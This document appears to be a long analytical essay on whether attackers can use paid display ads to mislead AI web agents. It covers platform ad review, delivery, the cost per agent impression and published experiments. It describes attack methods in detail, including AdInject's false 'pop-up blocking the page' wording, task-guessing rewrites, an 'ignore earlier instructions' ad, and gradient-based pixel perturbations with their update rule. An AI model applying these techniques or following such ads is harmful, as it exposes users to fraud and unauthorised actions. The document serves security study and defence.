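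A deceptive ad would lack much of what reviewers normally look for. It could consist of a few sentences, a picture and a link, with no malware, scripts or banned product. The landing page might not need malware either, because a fake shop can take an agent's payment with an ordinary checkout form. Fake shops are common. *Paid to Look Like Truth* cites a study of 607,000 scam domains in which shopping was the largest category.

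Platform rules have a similar gap because they are written for people. Google's rule on misleading design protects "the user" from mistaking an ad for something else, and its examples describe things that confuse people. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) argues that such rules depend on a mature understanding of how people are persuaded and deceived, and that no comparable understanding exists yet for agents. Without it, platforms have little basis for writing rules about agents or checking whether advertisers follow them.

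Davidson and colleagues support this argument with an experiment on product, job and rental listings. When they added a short statement that broke none of the usual rules to a listing, some frontier models ranked that item higher. This is the best available evidence that text can comply with a platform's rules and still steer an agent. The result does not apply directly to display ads, because the models were choosing among options the user had asked about. Making an agent leave its task to click an ad may require a more forceful message, which reviewers would be more likely to notice. The method also depended on misleading material elsewhere on the web.

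But reviewers can read the ad's message, and few honest ads tell the reader that a click is needed to finish a task. Even a reviewer who doesn't recognise the ad as an attack on agents can reject it because it looks like a fake message.

It is unclear whether user reports would expose a malicious ad after approval. Someone whose agent clicks the ad may never see it, and so would not report it. But an advertiser usually cannot restrict an ad to agents, so most people who load the page will also see it, and some may report a strange notice. Showing the ad more widely gives more people the chance to report it.

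The attacker's best option is probably an ad that resembles an ordinary offer. Advertisers constantly claim to have exactly what the reader wants, and no rule on ad design forbids that. If the landing page is about something else and the advertiser hides this from Google, this breaks the rule on cloaking, but the violation is in the landing page, not the ad's wording. It is unknown whether agents would click such an ad as readily as they clicked AdInject's notice. No agent clicked the coffee ad, which is discouraging for an attacker, but that ad had nothing to do with the agents' tasks.

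### Ads against agents on live platforms

Several groups have searched the web for prompt injections, but none of their published accounts describes an ad placed on a live platform to mislead web agents.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found in Common Crawl by who had introduced them. Site operators wrote the large majority, while 17.6% came from outside contributors of content such as job postings and 1.8% from users' comments. Ads were not one of the categories. So outsiders do place instructions for AI systems on other people's sites, but the ones found so far were posted for free.

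Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to guide AI systems or keep them away. The malicious ones were generally crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

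The security company Forcepoint searched live sites for injections and found some plainly aimed at financial gain. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that one contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can make payments. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

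The absence of ads from these findings proves little, because Common Crawl generally stores pages before their ads load. The ad platforms are much better placed to look for ads aimed at AI agents, because they have a copy of every ad that advertisers submit. But Google's report for 2025 has no separate category for such ads, so Google would presumably count them under misrepresentation or abuse of the ad network.

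A platform could also test premise 2 directly by submitting ads like AdInject's to its own review, along with milder versions that follow the rules, and recording which ones pass. The platform would never show the ads on a page, so the test would put no one at risk.

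## Delivering the ad to an agent and into what the agent reads

Approval only makes an ad eligible to run. Under premise 3, the platform must also serve the ad on a page that an agent opens, and the ad must enter the capture that the agent's program sends to its model. But a platform may withhold ads from visitors it takes for bots, and an agent's program may skip the frame in which the ad loads.

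### Choosing pages instead of people

An advertiser can target ads by site, by topic, or by keywords that the platform matches against the text of each page. These settings require no information about individual visitors, but they help an attacker guess an agent's task. For example, an agent on a page about router passwords is probably trying to fix a router. A narrower topic allows a better guess but leaves fewer impressions to buy.

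Platforms also sell ads by audience, using a visitor's history. An agent that works in the user's browser carries the user's cookies, so a platform may treat it as the user. If the user looked at walking boots last week, the agent may get boot ads while shopping for soup. Such an ad reflects the user's past interests more than the current task, which makes audience targeting less useful to an attacker than page targeting.

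HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, publishes monthly figures on where agents go. In August 2026, online shops received 46% of the agent traffic it observed, media sites 36.2% and travel sites 16.3% (*State of Agentic Traffic*, 2026). About 80% of the activity was on product and search pages, a category that includes articles, and only 2.1% was on checkout and payment pages.

Media sites commonly sell display slots to outside advertisers. Many shops sell mainly sponsored listings, so an attacker who wants a display ad with its own landing page has less choice there than you would expect from the 46%. The figures also cover only sites that pay HUMAN Security for protection, and they can shift quickly. A month earlier, media sites ranked first with 43.5%.

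### Bot rules govern payment more than delivery

Google's *IAB compliance* describes how scripts in the page start ad requests, so a crawler that never runs scripts doesn't request ads. A real browser requests them automatically, whether a person or an agent is driving it. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that AI browsers sometimes load ads.

Platforms and publishers also serve ads to visitors that tools have already identified as bots. Adalytics, which investigates online advertising, found that the sites of well-known publishers served ads to bots. In some cases, a tool from the measurement company IAS had flagged the visitor as a bot, but the visitor still received ads from advertisers who seemed to be using IAS's protection.

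The advertising industry calls impressions and clicks from bots "invalid traffic". According to PPC Land, standards issued in October 2015 set out its two main classes. General invalid traffic comes from software that routine checks can catch, such as crawlers that identify themselves. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to detect, often because the software imitates a person.

Under either label, the main consequence is financial. Google's *About invalid traffic* counts impressions and clicks from automated software as invalid, and advertisers do not pay for those that Google detects before billing. Google credits advertisers where it can for invalid clicks it detects later, according to its *Invalid clicks*. A cancelled charge protects an honest advertiser's budget but not the agent, which has already read the ad. Google can stop the attack at this stage only if it recognises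 the agent before serving the ad, and Google considers it unlikely that anyone can identify all invalid traffic in advance.

Some protection against bots is also optional for the advertiser. Measurement companies sell tools that help advertisers avoid paying to show ads to software, but an attacker who wants to reach software has no reason to buy them.

Google defines invalid clicks as ones without genuine interest in the advertiser's business and gives automated traffic as an example. It is unclear whether this definition covers clicks by an agent working for a real person, such as one shopping for boots, because the agent is automated but the person's interest is genuine.

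The industry has not settled whether ads shown to AI agents count as valid impressions. The Media Rating Council, which sets US standards for audience measurement, lists exposure of "human-involved" agents among the grey areas of invalid traffic in its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026). It expects to complete new standards in phases by early 2027. The measurement company DoubleVerify includes sessions by the AI browsers Atlas and Comet in its analysis of invalid traffic, but an ad that only an agent sees may still count as a valid impression, according to MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*. PPC Land reports that HUMAN argues for a separate category for agents, alongside people and invalid traffic.

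Websites that block agents altogether are a more immediate obstacle to an attacker than these rules. HUMAN's customers blocked a record 21.9% of the agent traffic it observed in August 2026, up from 17.5% in July, which was nearly twice the May rate. A blocked agent usually doesn't receive the page, so it doesn't receive the ads either. The blocking rate across the whole web is probably lower, because these customers have bought a product for controlling bots.

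### Telling an agent from its user

An agent in a user's own browser looks much like the user to an ad platform, because the ad request comes from the same computer, with the same cookies and usually the same browser name. TollBit found that visits from Perplexity's Comet looked the same as a person's in websites' logs, where Comet appeared as ordinary Chrome. HUMAN, which sells a product meant to tell agents from people, warns that most analytics tools can't.

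More elaborate detection can find some of these agents. HUMAN combines the browser's stated identity with behavioural signals and, where available, information from publishers. In August it attributed 40.7% of agent traffic to Comet, 22% to Anthropic's Chrome extension and 4.1% to Atlas. About two thirds of the traffic it identified came from agents that work in a browser on the user's own computer, which are also the agents most likely to have access to the user's accounts.

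Google's auto browse is missing from the sources HUMAN names, which together account for about 98% of the total. Either few people use Google's agent on these sites or HUMAN doesn't recognise it. The second explanation is plausible because auto browse runs inside ordinary Chrome. If so, HUMAN's figures understate agent traffic.

Timing makes detection harder for ad platforms. The browser often requests ads while the page is loading, before the agent has scrolled or clicked. A platform that relies on behaviour must then use behaviour recorded on earlier pages or decide after it has served the ad.

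### Agents' share of page views

Estimates of bot traffic are a poor guide to how many agents see ads. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) attributes more than half of internet traffic to non-human visitors and calls it "agent traffic", which is misleading because the figure covers every kind of bot. IBM's *The web's top user?* gives Cloudflare's live estimate as 57.6% of HTTP requests. A request can be for a page, an image or data, and many of the bots that make them never load an ad.

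According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, agents and agentic browsers generated 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025 on the sites the company observed. Crawlers that collect training data generated 74%, and scrapers that fetch current information for AI products generated 24%.

MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes HUMAN's chief executive as saying, when the report came out, that about 2% of the online traffic observed was agentic and about half was machine-based. His 2% and the report's figure for agents, 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, can't both be right if they cover the same period. If half of all traffic is automated, AI-driven traffic is at most half of the total, so agents account for at most 0.85% of all traffic. He most likely rounded 1.7% to 2% and left out the words "of AI-driven traffic".

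An advertiser needs to know agents' share of impressions, which differs from their share of traffic. Suppose that people make up half of all traffic, that people and agents load ads at the same rate, and that no other bots load any. With agents at 0.85% of traffic, their share of impressions would be

0.85 / (50 + 0.85) ≈ 1.7%

This is an upper estimate for HUMAN's customers in December 2025, because it treats all automated traffic as AI-driven. If AI systems generated about 30% of automated traffic, the same calculation gives 0.5%. Other bots load some ads, which would lower the share further.

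Agent traffic has grown since then, and the monthly changes HUMAN reports imply that it was about 40% higher in August 2026 than in May. The monthly figures don't include agents' share of all traffic, so any estimate of that share is still rough. Agents probably account for less than 2% of impressions on an ordinary site, and possibly well under 1%.

DoubleVerify found that AI bots accounted for up to 15% of clicks in media without the kind of protection it sells. That figure is a maximum and includes scrapers as well as agents. It supports the view that AI systems receive ads, but it doesn't show how often web agents see them.

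### Reading across a frame

When a display ad on a recipe site loads in a cross-origin iframe, the ad's scripts can't read the recipe, the user's login for the site or anything typed into the site's forms. Scripts on the recipe page can't read the ad's document either.

This separation restricts what scripts can do with another site's data. It does not stop anyone looking at the window from seeing the recipe and the ad together, and browsers' designers could reasonably leave it to people to distinguish them. An agent's program also has a view across both documents, because it reads them through a browser extension or a debugging interface with more access than either site's scripts. It can then combine what it reads into one observation:

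```
[12] heading "Lentil soup"
[13] text "Rinse the lentils and chop the onion."
[40] iframe "Advertisement"
[41]   text "Sponsored"
[42]   link "Brown walking boot Winter boots, 20% off Shop now"
[50] button "Email this recipe"
```

The indentation still marks the frame, but the model receives both sites' text in one list, and this simplified version does not show which domain supplied the ad. The ad's script cannot press button 50, but an agent that follows an instruction in the ad could, because the agent is allowed to act on the whole page. The browser has still enforced its rules correctly, since no script has crossed the frame boundary.

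Whether the ad's text reaches the model depends on the agent's software. Chrome's debugging interface returns the accessibility tree of one frame at a time, by default the main page's, so a simple agent could miss an ad inside another frame. BrowserGym, the framework that Wang and colleagues used for their VisualWebArena runs, collects the tree of every frame and merges them. Playwright MCP, Microsoft's tool for connecting AI models to a browser, also includes frames in its page snapshots. Browser Use, another open-source framework, has a setting for whether to process cross-origin frames.

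An agent that can't read frames will fail at ordinary tasks, because payment forms, maps and embedded documents often load in them. Developers therefore have good reason to include frames in what the agent reads, though they could leave out known ad domains or restrict which origins it can read.

A screenshot includes an ad in any frame, as long as the ad is in the visible part of the page when the program takes the picture. Many publishers don't load an ad until the visitor scrolls near its slot, so an agent that finds the ingredients at the top of the page may never load the ads at the bottom. Even an ad at the top can load too late, because the auction and download take time and some programs capture the page as soon as its main content has loaded.

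Size also affects whether an agent responds to an ad it can see. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o with Set-of-Marks clicked a pop-up covering about 8% of the screen in 93.99% of runs. Enlarging the pop-up to 12% made almost no difference, but shrinking it to 4% with the same wording reduced the rate to 37.96%.

A common display ad measures 300 by 250 pixels, which is about 8% of a 1280 by 720 browser window but only 3.6% of a 1920 by 1080 one. On a larger screen, an ordinary ad may therefore be closer to the version that worked in just over a third of runs. The comparison is inexact because the experiment also shrank the text, while a real ad's text stays the same size in pixels in a larger window. But many agents shrink their screenshots before sending them to the model, which would shrink the text too.

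### AdInject's mock ad server

The ad server that Wang and colleagues wrote for their experiment avoided all these uncertainties. It connected to the test browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface developers use to inspect and control a running browser, and set a script to run at the start of every new page. The script built the ad from HTML elements and added them to the page's own document. The server also detected new tabs and set the script to run there.

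The ad was therefore part of the page rather than inside a frame. This probably made little difference in the VisualWebArena runs, because BrowserGym would have merged a frame's contents into the observation anyway. It could matter a great deal for an agent that reads only the main document.

The server also guaranteed that the agent would receive the ad. No platform checked whether the visitor was a bot, and the ad stayed available until the agent clicked it. In real use, an agent that opens five pages may trigger five auctions and see the attacker's ad once or not at all. An ad blocker that stops requests to ad companies would not have blocked the test ad, because the script came from the test software.

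Huang and colleagues also bypassed delivery, by placing their ads directly in the slots of simulated websites.

A publisher could test delivery fairly cheaply by running a harmless ad containing an invented word through a real platform on its own site, sending several agents to the page, and searching their captures for the word. Comparing the numbers of agent visits, impressions, and captures containing the word would show at which step ads fail to reach the agents. The test would also show whether the platform later marked those impressions as invalid.

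### The price of one agent impression

Because an advertiser usually can't buy impressions from agents alone, an attacker also pays to show the ad to people. Advertising prices are often quoted as CPM, the cost of 1,000 impressions. If *s* is agents' share of impressions, then 1,000 impressions include 1,000 × *s* that go to agents. The cost of one agent impression, *k*, is therefore

*k* = CPM / (1000 × *s*)

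Suppose that the CPM is $2 and that agents account for 0.5% of impressions, which fits the rough range above. The attacker then pays $2 for five agent impressions and 995 human ones, or $0.40 per agent impression.

| Agents' share of impressions | Cost per agent impression at a $2 CPM | At a $10 CPM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.5% | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| 1.7% | $0.12 | $0.59 |
| 100% | $0.002 | $0.01 |

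Refunds for invalid traffic barely change these prices. If the platform recognised every agent impression and charged nothing for it, the attacker would still pay for the 995 people, and the cost would fall only from $0.40 to about $0.398. Lost auctions cost nothing, because an advertiser pays only for the impressions it wins, but strong competition raises the CPM.

The formula doesn't account for ads that load but never enter the agent's observation. If the agent's program captures only half of the ads that load, each ad the model reads costs twice as much, or $0.80 in the example.

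Targeting lowers the cost if it raises agents' share by a larger factor than it raises the price. For example, if a group of sites had three times the usual share of agents at twice the usual CPM, *k* would fall by a third. But an attacker has to find such sites, and published figures like HUMAN's cover whole industries rather than individual pages.

At $0.40 each, 1,000 agent impressions cost $400, which a small criminal operation can afford. Getting them takes 200,000 impressions, and the other 199,000 go to people who might notice a strange ad and report it.

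The last row of the table describes an audience of only agents. Some in the industry want to treat agents as a separate audience, and an opinion article in AdExchanger argues that marketers should measure agents' responses separately from people's. If platforms also let advertisers buy impressions from agents alone, the same $2 would reach 1,000 agents instead of five, and no person would see the ad.

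## Misleading an agent without knowing its model or its user's goal

At $0.40 per agent impression, an ad suited to only one agent in a hundred costs $40 for each suitable agent that reads it. An attacker who buys ad space therefore needs a message that works on most of the agents that load the page. According to premise 4, a single message can do this even if the attacker doesn't know the agents' models or tasks.

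In earlier experiments, agents clicked Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups far less often when the text contained a guess at the user's request instead of the request itself. AdInject avoids this problem by not referring to any particular task.

### A reason to click that suits any task

Wang and colleagues wanted the agent to see the click as "a necessary step to complete its intended task", so they wrote an ad that claims to be covering content the agent needs and has a button to close the ad. Because the claim is about the page, it applies equally to an agent looking for lentil soup and one comparing used bicycles. The attacker doesn't have to name the task, because the model receives the user's request in the same input as the ad and can connect the ad's mention of "the task" to that request.

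The ad also works when the attacker knows little about the agent's software. It identifies its button by the printed label rather than by coordinates or an element number, so an agent can find the button however its program represents the page. GPT-4o agents that received only screenshots clicked the ad in more than 80% of runs on both sets of OSWorld tasks. This result removes some of the doubt that Zhang and colleagues' "click here" test raised about such agents.

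Web agents also routinely have to close the cookie notices and newsletter invitations that cover many pages, and an agent that never did so would often get stuck. AdInject gives a false reason for an action that is often correct, so developers can't solve the problem by training agents to ignore all close buttons.

### Five ads compared

To test their principle, Wang and colleagues compared their ad with four others. They ran each of 72 VisualWebArena tasks, previously selected by Wu and colleagues, three times, for a total of 216 runs per combination of ad and model. The agents used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the accessibility tree and a screenshot, and could take up to 30 steps. An attack counted as a success if the agent clicked the ad at any point in the run.

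| Ad | Click rate, GPT-4o | Click rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ad for coffee | 0% | 0% |
| Command to ignore all earlier instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Virus warning | 20.83% | 1.39% |
| Guess at the user's request | 4.17% | 3.24% |
| AdInject's claim to be blocking the page | 93.51% | 66.67% |

The coffee ad was the control. No agent clicked it, so the clicks on the other ads must come from their wording, not from a general habit of clicking ads. The differences are also too large to be chance. GPT-4o clicked AdInject's ad in about 202 of the 216 runs, while Claude clicked the virus warning in 3. GPT-4o clicked AdInject's ad after one step on average, so in most runs it had barely started on the user's task.

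The command to ignore instructions probably failed because it openly contradicted the user's request, and developers train models to follow the user in such conflicts.

An agent that clicks AdInject's ad is still carrying out the user's request, but it is acting on a false statement about what the request requires. Training a model to refuse orders from web pages gives little protection against false statements, because an agent has to accept most of what pages state, such as prices, opening hours and error messages. To resist AdInject, the model has to judge whether the statement is true, which is harder than recognising that an advertiser has no right to give orders.

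Deception alone isn't enough, though. The virus warning also makes a false claim, but a virus has no obvious connection with finding a bicycle, so an agent can ignore the warning. AdInject's claim gives the agent a reason to click that comes from the user's request.

The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate this difference. The virus warning combined a false claim with an order to ignore the agent's last instruction, the kind of order that models are trained to refuse. The ads also differed in tone and button labels, and AdInject's ad contains a request to click as well as a reason. A cleaner test would change only the reason.

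Virus warnings have worked much better in some tests than in others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on OSWorld, agents that used GPT-4 Turbo and plain screenshots clicked a virus pop-up in 90.0% of steps, almost as often as a pop-up that summarised the user's request. On VisualWebArena, where GPT-4o also received the warning as text, the figure was 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text explains the difference. If so, familiar scams are a poor choice for an attacker who wants one message to work on many agents, since models may have learned to recognise them in text but not in screenshots.

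In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AdInject's claim was partly true. A pop-up did cover part of the page, and clicking the button removed it, which would not happen on a live site. The click rate therefore measures how readily agents close a pop-up as well as how readily they believe a lie. Wang and colleagues removed the ad after one click because agents that saw no change assumed the click had failed and tried again. A real ad might still be there when the agent came back, so it could get several clicks from the same agent.

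Adding a screenshot made agents more likely to click the ad, even though they could have used it to check that the ad covered only about 8% of the screen. GPT-4o clicked in 73.15% of runs with the accessibility tree alone, which omits positions, and in 93.51% when it also had the screenshot. For Claude 3.7, the rates were 37.92% and 66.67%. Seeing a box drawn on top of the page probably made the ad's claim more believable, and neither model seems to have used the image to test it.

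### Deception without orders in other studies

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 234 altered web pages. One alteration added a switch, already turned on, that signed the user up for a paid membership unless the agent turned it off. The switch contained no instructions for the agent, yet the attack succeeded nearly every time with most of the agents. Only OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, showed some resistance.

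In another test, Chen and colleagues hid commands in a privacy policy, alongside language that made it seem legitimate to collect personal data irrelevant to the task. The attack succeeded in 66% to 74% of cases against agents based on GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek. The attackers controlled the page, which an advertiser doesn't, but the results support the view that agents are most vulnerable to content that appears to belong to the task, such as a privacy policy.

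Huang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that presenting a click as a requirement works better than presenting it as an offer. Agents clicked in 52.4% of runs with pop-ups that described the click as a security check or something else they had to complete first, and in 34.6% of runs with ads that promised a shortcut or an assistant. The wording may explain only part of this gap, because only the pop-ups covered the page. Click rates also differed greatly between models, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely clicked either kind.

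### Guessing the task from the homepage

AdInject has an optional second stage that brings the user's goal back in as a guess. Before running the ad, the attacker gives a model the homepage of the chosen site and asks for the ten tasks that visitors most likely want to do. The model then works those tasks into the ad. Wang and colleagues write the two steps as

Î = G(P_I, S, T)

AD_opti = G(P_R, AD_orig, Î)

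Here *G* is the attacker's model, for which Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o. *S* is a screenshot of the homepage and *T* is its accessibility tree. *P_I* is the prompt for listing likely tasks, and Î is the resulting list. *P_R* is the prompt for rewriting the original ad, AD_orig, and AD_opti is the rewritten ad. The attacker runs this process once for each site and never needs to contact the agents that will read the ad.

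For the classifieds site in VisualWebArena, the new text mentioned browsing listings, contacting sellers, posting an ad, and searching by keyword, category or location. Anyone familiar with classifieds could have listed these activities without a model.

| Model and input | Original ad | With guessed tasks | Extra clicks in 216 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 73.15% | 79.17% | about 13 |
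| GPT-4o, tree and screenshot | 93.51% | 94.90% | about 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accessibility tree | 37.92% | 63.89% | about 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree and screenshot | 66.67% | 77.32% | about 23 |

Rewriting the ad helped most where the original was least effective. For GPT-4o with the screenshot, the three extra clicks in 216 runs could easily be chance, and there was little room for improvement. Claude's gain with the accessibility tree alone is too large to dismiss as chance.

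Guesses at the user's request helped AdInject's rewritten ad, even though the ad based on such a guess had almost completely failed. The failed ad relied mainly on the guess to attract a click, so an agent with a different task had no reason to click. The rewritten ad still claims to be blocking the page, which remains relevant even if all ten guesses are wrong.

The guesses may not have caused the improvement. In Wang and colleagues' example, the rewritten ad is also several times longer and asks the agent to click a second time. They could have separated these effects by adding the same amount of text about tasks unrelated to the site. If that version had worked equally well, the gain would have come from repetition.

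The second stage also makes a large campaign more work to run. The original ad can run on any site without changes, but an ad that uses guessed tasks has to be adapted to each site, and the platform reviews every new version. An advertiser who targets pages by topic may already know more about an agent's likely task than they could learn from a homepage.

### Images that imitate buttons

Wang and colleagues used only text, but an ad's image can also carry its message. In *Magnetic Ads*, a 2025 University of Washington course project, Navot tried two ways of doing this. Both target visual grounding, the stage at which an agent finds where to click on a screenshot.

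In the simpler attack, the ad contains a visible imitation of the button the agent is looking for. Navot made such ads for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Molmo. Making each ad took fewer than five queries to the target model, and the ad then fooled that model in all three attempts. Like AdInject, this attack needs no access to the model's parameters.

However, the evidence for it is thin. Navot asked the models where to click to get a deal, so choosing an ad that offered one was not clearly a mistake. Navot also showed a different successful ad for each of the three models and did not report whether one ad would fool them all. The attacker still has to guess which button the agent is looking for, whereas AdInject's ad includes its own button and a reason to click it.

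### Changes to an image that people can't see

Navot's other attack changes the pixels of an ordinary ad too slightly for a person to notice. It relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output. Calculating them directly requires the model's parameters.

The procedure begins with a false label stating that the button is inside the ad. The attacker's program runs the model on the page, measures how far its output is from the false label, and moves every pixel value in the ad slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this many times. Each update is

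p ← clip(p − ε × sign(g), p₀ − δ, p₀ + δ)

where *p* is the current value of one colour in one pixel, *p₀* is its original value, *g* is the gradient and ε is the size of the step. The clip function keeps the value within δ of the original, so the ad continues to look normal. A smaller δ makes the change harder to see but takes longer. With δ at about 0.1 of the full colour range, the attack worked after 50 rounds, in less than a minute on a laptop, but distorted the ad slightly. At about 0.02, the change was practically invisible but took around 600 rounds.

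Navot demonstrated this only on a small object detector, YOLOv8 Nano, after training it on about 60 screenshots from three shopping sites to find four kinds of page element. The altered ad made the detector report those elements inside the ad, even when the ad was moved or placed on other pages. But the test did not include a complete agent, so it did not show whether these false detections would lead one to click the ad.

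The attack also stopped working at a different screen resolution, or after a small change in how the model's software prepared the image. Navot considers this acceptable because advertisers typically know a visitor's device when they bid. But they can't tell from the device how the agent's program will shrink or crop the screenshot, so they could still prepare the wrong image.

Colour can cause the same problem. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) point out in *EnvInjection* that the colours in a screenshot don't exactly match those in the page's code, because the computer first adjusts them to the monitor. When they applied perturbations made for the screenshot directly to the page's pixels, the attack had a 0% success rate on all five models they tested. They then trained a neural network to imitate each monitor's colour adjustment and accounted for it when calculating the perturbations,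 which raised the success rate to between 96.3% and 97.5%.

WebInject, an attack that Wang, Bloch and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in 2025, requires far more than an ad slot. The attacker must have the model's parameters and control the page's source code, including a script that redraws the page. The attacker must also choose in advance which monitors and user requests to prepare for. In one test, paraphrasing the requests lowered the success rate only from 98.8% to 95.7%. But the researchers did not test whether an image made for one of their five open models would work on a closed model such as GPT-4o.

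### Transfer between models

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one used to create it. An attacker who puts altered images in ads needs them to transfer, because a single ad will reach agents that run on many different models, and the companies behind the best-known products keep their models' parameters secret.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. Its attack, WebMirage, is closer to advertising than WebInject is, because the attacker controls only one image, such as a product thumbnail, and cannot change the page around it. The researchers prepared each image by simulating many versions of the page, with the image in different positions and among different products, and by concentrating on the few words of the model's output that decide what the browser clicks.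 Across 2,250 tasks on agents with open models, the altered image made the agent choose the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average.

Han and colleagues then tried images made for one model on others, without changing them. The images worked in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases on closely related models, such as a newer version of the same model, but in 4.5% to 23.8% of cases on models with a different architecture. They still raised the probability that the unrelated models gave to the attacker's preferred click, but usually not by enough to change what the agent did.

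Wu and colleagues' earlier result fits this range, since their altered photos misled GPT-4o in 10% of tasks even after they had tuned them on several public models. As a rough illustration, suppose that one agent in ten uses a close relative of the attacker's model and the rest respond like the unrelated models that Han and colleagues tested. With the average rates for each group, the image would work on

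0.1 × 87.8% + 0.9 × 15.5% ≈ 23%

of agents. This may be generous, because those unrelated models were also open ones, and nobody has measured how WebMirage's images affect the closed models in popular products.

Unlike AdInject, WebMirage also depends on the user's goal. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact request, since rewording it reduced success only from 94.1% to 89.8%. But when the altered item was irrelevant to the user's goal, agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. An altered photo of boots might lead an agent to choose those boots over others, but it would be unlikely to distract an agent looking for soup. The method therefore suits sponsored product listings better than display ads.

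Text transfers between models more easily than altered images do, because models from different companies are trained on the same languages. They process a claim that something is blocking the page in much the same way, whereas an altered image exploits details of how one family of models processes pixels. People can't see the attack in an altered image, but AdInject's readable message is more practical for an advertiser who doesn't know which agents will load the page.

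### What an advertiser can find out

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker no feedback because they considered it infeasible to learn anything about the agents once an ad is running. A real advertiser can still run private tests and count clicks, but these two methods provide different amounts of information.

Testing an ad privately takes little money or time. Wang and colleagues spent about $2,000 on model access for all their experiments, which covered several agents, two benchmarks and many versions of the ad. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an average run took 138 seconds with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 219 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol, so 100 consecutive runs would take about four hours and six hours, respectively. A private test page avoids ad platforms and their review, but the company that runs the agent may still notice the tests because its model processes every page.

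Once the ad is live, click counts are a less precise guide because most of the clicks may come from people. If *N* is the number of impressions, *s* the agents' share of them, *a* the agents' click rate and *h* the click rate of people, then

total clicks = *N* × (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*)

Suppose an attacker buys 200,000 impressions for $400, agents account for 0.5% of them, and one person in a thousand clicks. People produce about 199 clicks. If 40% of agents click, they add 400, and a better version of the ad that persuades 60% adds 600, a difference the attacker can easily see. But if only 2% of agents click, they add 20, and doubling their click rate adds another 20, a gap that chance alone could produce between two versions. The click count is therefore most useful to an attacker who already has a fairly successful ad.

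The landing page's server records every visit, so the attacker doesn't depend on the platform's count. An agent in a user's browser may look like an ordinary visitor there too, so this record doesn't fully separate agents from people.

The platform's ad selection might also help the attacker. If agents supplied a large share of the clicks and the platform didn't discard them as invalid, the software that chooses ads and headlines could gradually favour wording that agents respond to, even if the attacker did nothing.

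It is less clear how much feedback improves an attack. Huang and colleagues compared ANGLER, which learns from earlier attempts, with an attacker that chose among the available attacks at random. Learning raised the average completion rate from 15.24% to 20.36% across eight models, and from 25.4% to 41.2% for GPT-4o. These averages include attacks written directly into the user's request, which an advertiser can't edit.

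Huang and colleagues tested three parts of ANGLER by removing them one at a time, using the open model Qwen3-VL. The completion rate fell from 14.6% to between 10.3% and 12.0%. But 14.6% was the best of three runs of the full system, and the three averaged 12.6%, so some of the loss may be chance.

The click rate stayed between 39.4% and 41.2% in every version. No version removed all three parts at once, so the test doesn't rule out a larger combined effect. Still, feedback seems to help an attacker less in getting the click than in leading the agent to the harmful action afterwards. An advertiser can collect that kind of feedback too, because the landing page's server records what each visitor does there, including which forms they submit.

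## How often agents click, and how often a click leads to harm

Premise 5 holds only if enough clicks lead to harm to repay the cost of the ads. Testing it requires measuring the click rate and the completion rate. The click rate is the share of runs in which an agent clicks the malicious ad. The completion rate is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved, such as sending an unauthorised message from the user's account. If 100 agents load an ad, 60 click it and 10 of those send the message, the click rate is 60% and the completion rate is 10%.

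Researchers publish both numbers as "attack success rate", so their results are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues use the term for clicks, while Huang and colleagues use it for completed goals. AdInject's 94% and ANGLER's 14% therefore measure different events, and comparing them doesn't show whether agents have become safer.

### Clicks on AdInject's pop-up

Wang and colleagues tested their pop-up on VisualWebArena and on 43 OSWorld tasks that involve a browser. In 17 of the OSWorld tasks, the agent uses the browser's own functions, for example to clear the history. In the other 26, it looks for something on a website. The agents could take up to 15 steps on OSWorld and 30 on VisualWebArena.

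The ranges in this table cover the different forms in which the agents received the page.

| Model | VisualWebArena | OSWorld, browser operation | OSWorld, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.15–93.99% | 80.39–86.27% | 78.21–96.15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.92–66.67% | 47.06–66.67% | 35.90–44.87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.49–67.13% | 66.67–84.31% | 41.03–43.59% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Not tested | 21.57% | 24.36% |

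These figures are now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer generations of models since May 2025. The click rate depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o clicked in most runs with every version of the page, while UI-TARS, a small open model trained specifically to operate screens, clicked in fewer than a quarter of runs.

Wang and colleagues suspect that UI-TARS clicked less often because it stays more focused on the user's goal. Its screenshot-only input doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o clicked in 80.39% and 94.87% of runs with the same kind of input. The UI-TARS results come from only 51 and 78 runs, but the gap between the two models is too wide to be due to chance.

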